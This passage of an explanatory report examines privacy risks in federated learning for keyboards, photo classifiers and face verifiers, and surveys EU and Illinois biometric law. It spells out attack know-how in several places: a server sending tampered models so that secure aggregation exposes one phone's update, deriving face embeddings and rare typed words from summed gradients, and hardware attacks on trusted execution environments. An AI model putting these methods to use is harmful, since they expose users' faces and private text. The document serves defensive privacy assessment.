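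These limits matter because a company could add fake phones to a round. If every phone except Alice's is fake, the company can subtract the fake phones' known contributions from the sum to get hers. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, note that systems of this kind are vulnerable to fake participants. A malicious server could also impersonate real phones when it passes on the keys they use to agree on masks. The 2016 design leaves this risk in place, partly because the key-exchange code is small enough for outsiders to audit.

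A server can also defeat secure aggregation without breaking the cryptography. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an attack in which the server sends different models to different phones in the same round. Alice's phone gets the normal model, while Bob's and Carol's get one with parameters that force their gradients to zero. In the three-phone example, the sum becomes 12 + 0 + 0, which is Alice's value. The masks still cancel, and the attack works just as well with thousands of phones.

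Forcing a gradient to zero is easy. A common kind of artificial neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so one with a very negative bias outputs zero for every photo or sentence. The gradient for its parameters is then zero.

Zeroing whole updates might look suspicious, so Pasquini and colleagues also developed a subtler attack that affects as few as two parameters out of millions. The server adjusts the target's model so that these two get a non-zero gradient only if the phone's data has a certain property, such as containing a particular photo. It makes everyone else's gradients for those parameters zero. The rest of the sum looks normal, but the server can tell from those two values whether the target's data has the property.

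*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends that phones check whether they have all received the same model. The check would stop both attacks, but it would not stop a server that sends every phone the same tampered model.

### Why a sum can still expose a face

Even a correctly computed sum of the phones' updates can reveal someone's face embedding if the model has a separate class vector for each person. The following calculation shows this for an ordinary softmax face recogniser. It is derived from the gradient formula, not taken from a published experiment.

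Suppose the model has class vectors for $K$ people, each phone computes one gradient from one photo of its owner, and secure aggregation adds up the gradients. All scores start out equal, for example because the class vectors and biases are all zero, so every probability is $1/K$. Write $P$ for the set of people who take part and $h_i$ for the embedding of person $i$'s photo. The row of the summed gradient that belongs to person $k$'s class vector is

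$$G_k=\frac1K\sum_{i\in P}h_i-\begin{cases}h_k & \text{if } k \text{ takes part},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first term is the same in every row. Subtracting the row of an absent person $a$ from the row of a participant $k$ removes it:

$$G_k-G_a=-h_k .$$

The server gets the participant's embedding exactly, apart from the minus sign. In the next table, Alice, Bob and Carol take part and Dan does not. Their three embeddings add up to $(4,4)$, so the shared term is $(1,1)$.

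| Person | Embedding | Row of the summed gradient | Row minus Dan's row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | (2, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−2, −1) |
| Bob | (1, 3) | (0, −2) | (−1, −3) |
| Carol | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Dan | Not in this round | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Better cryptography could not prevent this, because the server needs Alice's row to update her class vector. The sum also reveals whose embedding it is, since that row belongs to Alice.

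Adding more people to the model makes the problem worse. With 6,500 phones in a round and 10 million people in the model, the shared term is only 0.00065 times the average embedding. Alice's row is almost exactly her embedding with the sign reversed, so the server hardly needs to subtract the shared term. If her phone computes its gradient from several photos, the row gives the server the average of their embeddings, which may describe her face better than a single photo.

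The result is exact only in this simple set-up. If everybody in the model takes part, there is no absent person's row to subtract, and the server can recover only the differences between embeddings. As training continues, the scores become unequal and the rows of absent people stop being identical. Several training steps on each phone would make the result even less exact. But nearly all the useful signal in Alice's row still comes from Alice, which is the main reason for the leak.

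*ACCESS-FL* (2024) summarises an earlier study that derived an upper limit on how much a sum of updates reveals about one user's data. This limit falls in proportion to the number of users. Tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures also showed less leakage with more users, and more leakage over more rounds. Both datasets have only ten classes, which all the users can share, so the finding is reassuring for a photo classifier but doesn't apply to a class vector that depends on a single phone. FedUV avoids such vectors because all phones change one shared matrix.

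### Common words and rare surnames

The same formula explains why summing protects some words better than others. Suppose 1,000 phones each send the gradient for one typed word. Fifty users typed "the", and one typed a rare surname. The row for "the" contains the sum of 50 embeddings, each from a different unfinished sentence, and the server can't easily separate them.

The row for the surname contains only one such embedding. If the model gives the surname a probability of one in a million on every phone, the other 999 phones together add only about 0.001 times an average embedding. So the server gets a nearly exact embedding of what one user typed just before the surname. It could guess that text, run each guess through the model, and see which embedding matches.

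Unlike a row in the face recogniser, a surname's row in a keyboard model doesn't show whose phone the update came from. The text may still identify the writer, especially if few people know anyone with that surname. Gboard's old model avoided part of this problem because all rare surnames shared its "unknown" row.

Google faced this problem when it wanted to add new words to Gboard's dictionary. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes a method in which each phone enters its unknown words in a table and secure aggregation adds up the tables. The server can read every word in the total and how often it occurs. It can't link a word to a phone, but a word may itself identify its owner if it is a username or credit card number. Sun and Sun acknowledge that secure aggregation alone doesn't hide such words from the server.

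Their alternative builds words one character at a time. If the server has found that many unknown words start with "CO", a phone whose owner typed "COVID-19" votes only for "COV". Each phone adds noise to its votes before sending them, and about 500,000 users vote on each character. The server drops beginnings with few votes, so it never collects votes on the rest of a rare word. The noise on each phone gives a weak privacy guarantee for each word ($\varepsilon = 10$), but combining so many noisy votes strengthens it to $\varepsilon = 0.315$ for anyone who sees only the results.

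This stronger protection made it much harder to find new words. Those found made up only 16.8% of the unknown words in English and 17.5% in Indonesian, even though both languages have millions of Gboard users. For languages with fewer users, Google began experimenting with protected server hardware instead.

### Rebuilding the personal part on each phone

A phone can also send only changes to the shared parameters, leaving out the personal ones. *Federated Reconstruction* (Singhal, Sidahmed and colleagues, 2021) reports using this approach to recommend stickers and animated pictures in a keyboard. *A Scalable Approach for Partially Local Federated Learning* (Singhal, 2021) identifies the keyboard as Gboard.

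Their model gives each user a vector $p$ that describes the user's taste and each sticker a vector $q$. The product $p\cdot q$ predicts how much the user will like the sticker. If the server had the user vectors, it could multiply them by the sticker vectors and learn everyone's preferences. One round of training therefore keeps them on the phones:

1. The server sends the phone the sticker vectors.
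2. The phone creates a random user vector and trains it on its owner's choices, without changing the sticker vectors.
3. The phone then holds the user vector fixed and trains the sticker vectors.
4. The phone sends back the changes to the sticker vectors and can delete the user vector.

With Federated Reconstruction, any phone can build its own user vector when it needs one, and a single training step is usually enough to get most of the benefit. If phones instead stored their vectors between rounds, most users would have none, because most phones never take part in training. Those that do may take part only once, so their stored vectors would quickly become outdated.

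In a test on film ratings, the method correctly predicted 43.3% of ratings for people who had not taken part in training. A model trained on one server predicted 40.8% correctly for such people when their phones rebuilt the user vectors afterwards. With the method in the keyboard, users clicked on recommended stickers and pictures 29.3% more often.

Keeping the user vector on the phone does not fully hide it, though. With the usual squared-error loss, if the true rating is $r$, the gradient for a sticker vector is

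$$\frac{\partial}{\partial q}(r-p\cdot q)^2=-2(r-p\cdot q)\,p .$$

This gradient is a multiple of the user vector. For example, if the user vector is $p=(3,1)$, the rating is 5 and the prediction is 4, the gradient is $(-6,-2)$. After one training step, anyone who sees this phone's update can tell which stickers the user rated and work out the direction of the user vector, even though that vector never left the phone. This too follows from the formula, not from a published test. Secure aggregation would hide this information well for a popular sticker but poorly for one that only one person used. Singhal and colleagues leave it to future work to add differential privacy to the shared vectors.

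They also applied the method to a next-word model, which has no user vectors. Each phone kept 500 extra word vectors to itself and used them for words outside the shared dictionary, such as slang. This raised accuracy from 24.3% to 29.6% with a dictionary of 1,000 words, and from 26.7% to 27.7% with 10,000 words. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the smaller dictionary did better because more words fell outside it, which gave each phone more examples to train its extra vectors on. They caution that a small dictionary also limits the words a keyboard can suggest. Still, the experiment shows that a model without user vectors can have a personal part, and that the part most likely to contain names and private slang can stay on the phone.

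### A user vector that works like a name

A large language model may be too slow to run on a phone, in which case the phone has to send the personal vector to the server for each prediction. Ding, Niu and colleagues (2025) found in *Personalized Language Model Learning on Text Data Without User Identifiers* that one model with 1.8 billion parameters took more than 83 seconds to predict the next words on an Honor phone.

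A company may want its service to adapt to each user without collecting names or account numbers with their text. In one study, telling the model who wrote a book review made it 3.94% more accurate on average at predicting the rating, because some people give higher ratings than others. A phone could replace the name with a user vector that it has trained itself. But if it sends the same vector with every message, the server can use the vector as a user ID to connect all that person's messages.

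In Ding and colleagues' solution, the phone learns a probability distribution and draws a slightly different vector from it for each message. They propose two ways to make these vectors hard to trace. One uses distributions whose mixture can arise from many different sets of users, so the server can't work out each user's distribution from the vectors it receives. The other keeps users' distributions close together, so that even a server that knows them all will usually assign a vector to the wrong user. Accuracy improved by up to 5.69% over a model that had no personal information.

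This protects the vector but not the text sent with it. Orekondy and colleagues could match some anonymous blog updates to the bloggers from writing habits alone, and whole messages reveal more to a server than updates do. Random user vectors remove one easy way to track people but don't make them anonymous.

### Face unlock without sending the face

In *Privacy-Preserving Personal Model Training* (2017), Servia-Rodríguez, Wang and colleagues proposed training a shared model on volunteers' data, then letting each user's device adapt it without sending anything back. They tested this on 35 people who carried phones in their pockets while walking, sitting or climbing stairs. With about 20 or more examples from a new user, the adapted model recognised that person's activities better than the shared one.

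They expected the approach to work for detecting objects, faces or speakers, but not for recognition, where the classes on each phone differ from those in the shared model. For example, a model that distinguishes 35 volunteers has no class for a new phone's owner, whereas walking is the same class for everybody. They noted that plenty of public data exists for training on text or objects. For faces and voices, they suggested protecting the volunteers with differential privacy.

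Their objection applies to a classifier with a fixed list of people. A face verifier needs no new class, because the phones share only the network that computes embeddings. Each phone can store its owner's reference embedding, often called a template, without sharing it.

Apple's Face ID combines shared networks with templates of the owner's face that stay on the phone. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, Apple developed the networks with over a billion images, including infrared and depth images from studies whose participants gave informed consent. The phone encrypts the templates so that only the Secure Enclave, a protected part of its hardware, can use them. It does not include them in backups or send them to Apple. Apple's *Face ID & Privacy* (2025) adds that apps receive only a success-or-failure result.

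The templates can still adapt to a new beard or different make-up. If Face ID narrowly rejects a face and the user immediately enters the right passcode, the phone takes another picture and adds its embedding to the stored data. All of this learning happens on the user's own phone and applies only to that user.

Google's *Unlock your Pixel device with your face* describes a similar arrangement. A Pixel phone builds a face model from pictures taken during set-up, does not keep the pictures, and never sends the face model anywhere, including to other Google services.

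An owner who sends no updates is safe from every attack on updates. This protects owners much better than any of the federated face verifiers do, and it suggests that a company with enough consenting volunteers may not need federated training for face unlock. The volunteers bear the remaining training risk, since the finished network may contain traces of their faces. Someone who broke into the Secure Enclave could still steal a template.

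### Google's 2026 system

Google now takes nearly the opposite approach for its keyboard. Phones send their training data to Google, encrypted so that only approved programs can read it. These programs run in trusted execution environments, server hardware designed to keep data secret even from the people who operate it. The processor encrypts the memory and can sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying exactly which software it is running.

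Daly and colleagues describe a chain of checks that starts before a phone sends anything:

1. Google publishes the training program and a fingerprint of the approved server software in a public log.
2. The phone checks the log and gets an encryption key from a key service, which also runs in protected hardware.
3. The phone encrypts its data, attaches a policy that names the permitted program, and uploads both.
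4. The key service gives the decryption key only to hardware that proves it is running that program.
5. The program trains the model, adds privacy noise, and releases only the noisy results.

Outsiders can read the program and check that it adds the noise. In Google's example policy, the program stops if its privacy loss would exceed a $\rho$ of 0.58. Under the old system, phone owners could not verify what happened on the server.

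The key service also stops the operator from averaging out the noise by running the same round many times with fresh noise. For example, if the program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it may restart from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It may not restart from an earlier state, because that would release the round 200 model a second time.

### Better privacy for the same typing

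When all the data is available at once, the server can more easily limit how often it uses each phone's data. It no longer has to wait for phones to be charging and on Wi-Fi, so it can space out their contributions evenly. The table compares the two systems for an English model after 5,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds using one phone's data | 8 | 3 |
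| Fewest rounds between two uses | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for a $\rho$ of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The new system therefore needs only a little over half as much noise for the same guarantee. It also uses data from more people. For the Japanese model, it trained on all the data that 17.8 million phones uploaded in about six days, while the earlier system had 8.5 million contributors over 38 days.

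Google then tested an English model on real users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. The new model had a privacy loss of 0.215 zCDP, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use. With a $\delta$ of $10^{-10}$, Bun and Steinke's formula converts these figures to $\varepsilon$ values of about 4.7 and 8.3. People typed at about the same speed with both models and changed the keyboard's suggestions about as often. Training the new model took three weeks instead of two months.

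These are good results for a keyboard, but so far Google has used the system only for models with up to 10 million parameters. Larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected environment and faster communication between machines.

That limit also matters for face recognition. DP-FedEmb needs several people's photos in one data centre, and protected hardware could in principle combine them without revealing them to the company. But the network used in the DP-FedEmb research has more than twice as many parameters as any model Google has reported training this way.

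### Weaknesses in the protected hardware

The guarantee depends entirely on the hardware being secure, and researchers have broken both technologies that Google uses, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server and its memory and records the traffic. The data is encrypted, but the same data written to the same place always has the same encrypted form, so they could work out secret keys by watching for repeats.

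On an Intel server, Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that lets an attacker sign false attestations. The attacker could then pass off an ordinary computer as protected hardware. If this worked against Google's system, the key service might give the decryption keys to a machine whose operator can read everything. However, Chuang and colleagues demonstrated their attacks on blockchain and AI-hosting services, not on Google's servers.

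A quick fix is unlikely. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with a software update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, because AMD did not design SEV-SNP to withstand physical attacks.

Some attacks don't require opening the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind an attestation key from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Side channels can also reveal information, for example through how long a program takes or which parts of memory it uses. In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) point out that hardware makers leave it to developers to prevent these leaks, although the available defences are often too slow or too specialised. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues make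 a similar point about Intel's technology in *TDXRay*. Google researchers worked on both studies, and Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their closely related Google system does not yet protect against side channels.

### Who could still attack

The new system makes spying much harder for a curious employee, because there are no longer any individual updates to read. Those updates are the usual target of gradient inversion, the keyboard attacks and the trick of sending different models to different phones. Other participants also see less, since phones no longer download a new model in every round. The table compares what each attacker could learn, assuming that the cryptography works.

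| Attacker | Separate updates | Secure aggregation | Google's 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator who follows the procedure | Every phone's update | Sums of updates | Noisy models and which uploads each round used |
| Operator who tampers with software | Updates altered to reveal more | Possibly one phone's update | Data only if the hardware or the approved program has a flaw |
| Someone with physical access to the servers | Every phone's update | Sums of updates | Possibly the typing data itself |
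| Another participant | The model in each round it joins | The model in each round it joins | The finished model |

The main disadvantage, shown in the third row, is that a successful attack on the new system could give the attacker the text directly, whereas in the old system they still had to reconstruct it from an update. The data also stays in one place for days or weeks. The key service is supposed to delete old keys, but outsiders can't verify that it does so on time.

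Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that protected hardware is in a secure data centre. This helps customers who rent servers from a company they trust, but it helps much less when the possible attacker owns the data centre, as with Google and its keyboard. Users must still trust Google not to attach a probe to its machines, and the chip makers not to help it. This requires less trust than the old system did, because secretly modifying servers takes more planning and people than reading a file.

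## What a leak costs the person, and how the law treats it

People can't change their faces, so a leaked face can harm them for years, whereas a leaked message may do its damage the same day. The EU and Illinois both have special rules for faces and voices. These rules match the distinction between user-specific and user-agnostic models fairly closely, but they don't cover some of what updates can reveal.

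### What documented leaks have cost

The cases below involve stolen photos, open databases and careless publication, not attacks on federated learning. They show how much harm exposure can do, but not how likely a shared model is to cause it.

In 2021, the *South China Morning Post* reported on two people in China who had fooled the face check of a government tax system. They bought photos and identity details, animated the faces to make them nod and blink, and took over a phone's camera to feed in the videos. They then issued fake tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan ($76 million). A face rebuilt from a leaked embedding could be used the same way, but these two didn't need one because they could buy real photos.

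A stolen biometric can also become more dangerous with time. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. The agency thought the potential for misuse was limited, but warned that this could change as technology developed. If misuse does become easier, the victims can't replace their fingerprints.

A face can also be used to link a person across cameras and databases. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after software matched a shop's security footage to his driving licence photo. They held him for about 30 hours. His face had not been leaked, but the case shows that a link between a camera and a database can harm someone even when it is wrong.

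The closest case for typed text is ai.type, a keyboard app whose maker left a database of 31 million users open on the internet. ZDNet reported in 2017 that one table held 8.6 million pieces of text typed on the keyboard. The text included phone numbers, web searches and some email addresses with their passwords. Users could change their passwords, but they could not undo the exposure of their searches.

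Text can identify its writer too. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of names. *The New York Times* traced one of the numbers to Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia, partly because she had searched for people with her surname and for services in her town.

Some text stays harmful for years because it reveals facts that never change, such as a past diagnosis. Other text, such as a login code, is worthless within minutes. In 2018, a hacker copied the therapy notes of tens of thousands of patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics. Two years later, patients received demands for €200 in bitcoin to keep their notes secret. Therapists wrote those notes, but people type similar things to friends and doctors.

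So permanence is less of a difference between faces and text than it seems. A leaked face mostly harms someone by letting others open accounts or link records, while leaked text harms them through what it reveals. Leaking a face also does little further harm if the person's photos are already online, but few people have published their private messages.

### When a photo becomes biometric data in the EU

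The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), protects personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. A face can fall under three increasingly strict rules:

1. A photo of a recognisable person is personal data. Recital 51, an explanatory note in the law, adds that photographs are not automatically biometric data.
2. Under Article 4(14), biometric data results from specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, and it allows or confirms their unique identification. A face embedding made for recognition fits this description.
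3. Article 9(1) prohibits the use of biometric data to identify a person uniquely, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

The legal distinction is close to the one between face detection and face recognition. A face detector or a chair classifier may process millions of faces without being used to identify anyone, so the prohibition on biometric identification does not apply. The definition of biometric data also includes behaviour, so someone's typing rhythm could count, but the meaning of their words does not.

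In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an exception for biometric verification as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports that EU data protection authorities welcomed an exception for cases where the means of verification stay under the individual's sole control. That would suit a phone that stores its owner's face template. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a later draft would allow such verification only where it is necessary and proportionate, with appropriate safeguards.

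The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. The authorities objected strongly, warning that companies might design their systems to escape the GDPR while people's data remained exposed (Lexgo, *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*). On 21 October 2026, member states agreed their position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), which keeps the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the current rules apply until the two agree.

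### Illinois and the template on the phone

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 lets people sue companies over fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry. It excludes photographs and writing samples. Before collecting biometric data, a company must explain in writing what it will collect, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data within three years of its last contact with the person. A 2024 amendment limits damages by treating repeated scans of the same person by the same method as one violation.

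The legislators said they treated biometrics differently from social security numbers because "once compromised, the individual has no recourse", a finding quoted in the 2026 ruling in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (reproduced by FindLaw). That finding is slightly too strong. A company can cancel a stolen template and issue a new one scrambled differently, although anyone who has already rebuilt the face from the stolen template can keep using that face elsewhere.

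In *Barnett v. Apple*, users argued that Apple had violated BIPA through Touch ID and Face ID, which turn a fingerprint or face into a mathematical representation and store it on the user's device (Illinois Appellate Court, 2022). The court ruled for Apple. It held that possessing data means controlling it, and users could turn the features off and delete the data. Nobody had alleged that Apple kept the data on its servers. The court also held that users capture their own biometrics when they choose to use these features.

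In the harder Samsung case, the plaintiffs said that the company's Gallery app made a face template from every face in a user's photos, including those of friends and passers-by, and that users could not turn this off. In 2021, a federal judge had let a similar case against Apple's Photos app go ahead. But on 7 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, sided with Samsung because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that the company could access, change or use the templates. The judges compared the phone to an optical drawing aid, whose maker does not control the portraits that customers draw with it.

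Defence lawyers writing for the WLF (2026), a legal foundation, point out that the ruling binds only federal courts in that circuit. They add that a company would probably need a different defence if biometric data reached its servers. A month earlier, the same appeals court had revived a lawsuit alleging that a virtual try-on feature for glasses collected customers' face geometry. The plaintiffs' law firm, DiCello Levitt, describes that ruling in *Seventh Circuit Revives Illinois Biometric Privacy Class Action Against Gunnar Optiks* (2026).

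Federated training falls between keeping a face template on the phone and sending a face scan to a company. With FedFace, the company receives the class vectors, so it clearly controls something derived from a face. With FedUV, the company could argue that it received only an update, and a user could reply that the update was enough to calculate a face embedding. The Samsung ruling does not settle this dispute, because it concerned templates that stayed on users' devices.

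BIPA might even apply to a user-agnostic model. Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026) reports that the court has allowed Siri users to sue Apple as a group. They claim that Siri's speech recognition turns everything a user says into lists of numbers that can identify the speaker. Allowing the group lawsuit does not mean the court has accepted this claim, but the claim is technically plausible, since Tomashenko and colleagues could link a speech recogniser's updates to the same speaker.

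### When a model or an update is personal data

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, declined to make that a general rule. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. It cited, among other research, the 2015 attack that reconstructed faces from simple recognisers.

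The EDPB never considers a model anonymous if it is designed to provide information about the people in its training data. Its examples include a model trained to imitate a particular person's voice. A face recogniser with a class for each participant probably also qualifies, since its purpose is to recognise those people.

Regulators have to decide case by case whether other models are anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract a training participant's personal data from the parameters or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators should consider every method someone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account its cost and the available technology. They may require less testing for an internal model than for a public one, so a keyboard model on millions of phones would need thorough testing.

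The risk must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a keyboard model that has memorised one user's alarm code could fail the test even if it reveals nothing about anybody else. User-level differential privacy suits this test well because it also protects each user. The EDPB recommends that regulators check for such methods, but it does not say how small $\varepsilon$ has to be.

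It also warns that passing a test proves resistance only to the attacks in that test. In the experiments on language models, for example, noise that completely stopped DAGER barely affected the later attack TIGER. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, report that companies had hoped for more practical answers. Case-by-case assessment leaves them uncertain, but a fixed list of approved defences would soon be out of date.

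A regulator that cannot confirm that a company has made its model anonymous may find that the company has failed to show compliance with the GDPR. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the company trained it unlawfully.

Updates need a separate assessment. In *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor advise against assuming that updates are anonymous. They suggest asking whether someone could extract information about an individual from what the devices exchange, though they expect that reconstructing the original training data will be impossible in most cases.

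That expectation is reasonable for large photos and modern networks but too optimistic for keyboards, as Suliman and Leith's attack on Gboard's model showed. The question the two authorities suggest is also broader than whether someone can reconstruct the original data. An update that reveals a trait of someone in a photo contains information about that person, even if nobody can recover the photo.

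Removing names from updates does not make them anonymous either. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that data with names replaced by codes is still personal data in some circumstances, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. Google's 2023 system could link a phone's training reports to the owner's account, so it would have been hard to call the updates anonymous while Google held them.

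The UK Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) recommends considering attackers who observe gradients, a single device's update or changes in the model over time, and attackers who manipulate the model. If an organisation finds that updates could expose identifiable people, it should add other privacy protections.

### The Swedish hospital pilot

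Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, applied these ideas in 2022 when it gave legal advice to Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital. They wanted to train a model together to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The pilot used no real personal data, according to IMY's *Decentraliserad AI inom hälso- och sjukvården* (2023).

IMY found that each hospital probably had a legal basis for training on its own patients' data. But it judged that if the hospitals exchanged the resulting models, one could use membership inference or model inversion to obtain personal data from the other, though with considerable effort. The exchange would therefore disclose patient data, which Swedish law generally keeps secret. IMY did not examine whether an exception to that secrecy might apply, and it stressed that other kinds of federated learning could lead to a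 different conclusion. Its caution was reasonable here because, with only two participants, each could work out the other's exact contribution.

Valadi and colleagues report that the project was not extended as a result. They describe the risk as gradient inversion, whereas IMY's summary lists membership inference and model inversion. They also say that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, and increasingly present it as a way to share data responsibly if organisations assess the specific risks. This looks like a change of emphasis rather than a reversal, because IMY had never rejected federated learning in general. Several members of the research team also work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software.

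Researchers in Sweden have since worked on the problems that IMY identified. In *Can the use of privacy-enhancing technologies enable federated learning*, Brännvall, Linge and Östman tested differential privacy and a form of encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data. According to AI Sweden's *Five years of information-driven healthcare*, the pilot also led to LeakPro, a project that builds tools to measure how much a model leaks.

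### Where the law and the evidence part ways

The table applies the biometric rules to four kinds of data. Most entries are inferences from the rules and rulings above, because the cases did not involve federated training.

| Data | EU biometric rules | Illinois's BIPA |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | Do not apply | Does not apply |
| Update from a photo classifier | Apply only if someone uses it to identify a person | Probably does not apply |
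| Face class vector on a company's server | Apply | Probably applies |
| Face template that stays on the phone | May get an exception for verification | Does not apply to a phone maker without access |

The last two rows fit the technical evidence well, because a class vector on a server exposes a face far more than a template that stays on the phone does.

These laws cover typed text less fully than face scans. In the EU, Article 9 also protects information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, whatever form it takes. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. A large collection of private messages will almost certainly contain such items. But passwords, debts and family quarrels get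 only the ordinary protection for personal data. In Illinois, BIPA lets people sue over a face scan but not over leaked messages.

The EU's biometric rule also depends on why data is processed, but an attacker can use the same data for a different purpose. A company that trains a gender classifier is not trying to identify anyone, yet Melis and colleagues could detect particular people from such a model's updates. The prohibition on biometric identification would apply to an attacker who identified people this way. It would not apply to the company whose training made the attack possible, though the company would still have ordinary duties to protect the data.

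Both systems also focus more on the phone's owner than on the people in the owner's photos. The proposed EU exception covers people who control their own verification. In the Samsung case, the templates included friends and strangers who had no control over the phone, but the court considered only whether Samsung had control.

The legal status of data also doesn't show how well a company protects it. Google's older keyboard system collected updates, which may or may not count as personal data. Its 2026 system protects users better from curious employees, even though it collects the typing data itself, which certainly can count as personal data.

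## Threat analysis of a keyboard, a photo classifier and a face verifier

To judge how exposed people are, an assessor needs to know what a model learns as well as who runs it. Six questions cover both. They come from the attacks and protections that researchers have tested, not from an official standard:

1. Who sees single updates, sums or the finished model?
2. How many users contribute to each output or parameter?
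3. Does the training target repeat the input?
4. How alike are the members of a class?
5. Whom does the privacy guarantee cover?
6. What could an attacker do with what leaks?

The answers to questions 1 to 4 show which attacks are likely to work, and those to questions 5 and 6 show who remains unprotected and how serious a leak would be.

### How to answer the questions

For question 1, the assessor follows an update from the phone to the finished model and notes everyone who could read it on the way. Suliman and colleagues list five things that users have to trust: that the server follows the procedure, that nobody designed the model to leak, that the keys for secure aggregation are genuine, that each round includes enough real phones, and that the software offers no way around aggregation. If one fails, a server that should see only sums may see a single phone's update. The assessor should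 ask for evidence of all five, because the company's description of its system is not enough.

Question 2 needs a separate answer for each kind of output, because an average across outputs can hide the people at risk. If $N$ phones take part in a round and a share $q$ of them have examples of an output, about $Nq$ phones contribute to that output. The next table uses 6,500 phones per round, and the shares in its first three rows are invented.

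| Output | Share of phones with an example | Expected contributors per round |
|---|---|---|
| A common word | 90% | 5,850 |
| A guitar | 1% | 65 |
| A rare surname | 1 in 100,000 | 0.065 |
| One person's class vector | That person's phone only | At most 1 |

In about 94% of rounds, no phone would contribute to the surname. In about 97% of the remaining rounds, only one phone would, so adding up the updates would hardly hide its contribution.

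The answer to question 3 determines how much a leaked label reveals. Zhu and colleagues consider text generally harder to reconstruct than images. That is fair for attacks that search for the input, but with a keyboard the attacker can read the labels without searching. Zhu and colleagues also report that methods for inferring labels do badly when a phone makes several passes over its data in batches of more than about 50 examples. The attack on Gboard still recovered words from 256 sentences after many passes. One likely reason is that it only had to detect whether a word occurred, not count how often, and most dictionary words are unlikely to occur in any one person's text.

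To answer question 4, the assessor can imagine that one person withdraws all their data. The photo classifier's typical chair would look much the same, but if Alice withdrew, her class in the face verifier would disappear. The assessor can also run a model inversion attack and ask people to match the resulting images to photos of the participants.

Question 5 is about the unit of privacy, meaning how much data the guarantee hides at once. NIST's *event-level privacy*, defined in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), covers a single event, such as one transaction or one row of a table. A user-level guarantee covers everything on one phone, but that may be too narrow if other phones have data about the same person. *Subject Granular Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Marathe, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) calls this person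 a subject and proposes two algorithms that let each participant protect the subjects in its own data.

For question 6, the assessor should consider what the attacker could get more easily elsewhere, such as photos already online under the person's name.

### The answers for three systems

The table assumes that the server receives each phone's update separately. The photo classifier uses a modern network and large photos. The face verifier learns a class vector for each person and shares it with the server, as in FedFace. For question 5, the table assumes a user-level guarantee.

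| | Next-word keyboard | Object classifier for personal photos | Face verifier with one person per phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who sees what? | Server: every update. Phones: the shared model | The same | The same, but the server also gets every class vector |
| 2. Users per output | Thousands for a common word, perhaps one for a rare name | Many for most objects | One |
| 3. Does the target repeat the input? | Yes, it is the next typed word | No, it only names the objects | No, but the class vector stays close to the face embedding |
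| 4. How alike are class members? | The same word in different sentences | Varied objects from many homes | The same face in every photo |
| 5. Whom does the guarantee cover? | The device's owner, not the people they write about | The phone's owner, not everyone in the photos | The owner, but not if the company publishes accurate class vectors |
| 6. What could an attacker do? | Read messages, use passwords, blackmail someone | Profile the owner, detect a particular person or trait | Recognise the person elsewhere, try to pass a face check |
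| Test first | Recovering words from updates | Property inference | Rebuilding a face from what the server receives |
| Require | User-level noise before anyone can read the updates | Secure aggregation over many phones, with user-level noise | Class vectors and templates that stay on the phone |

### Testing the keyboard

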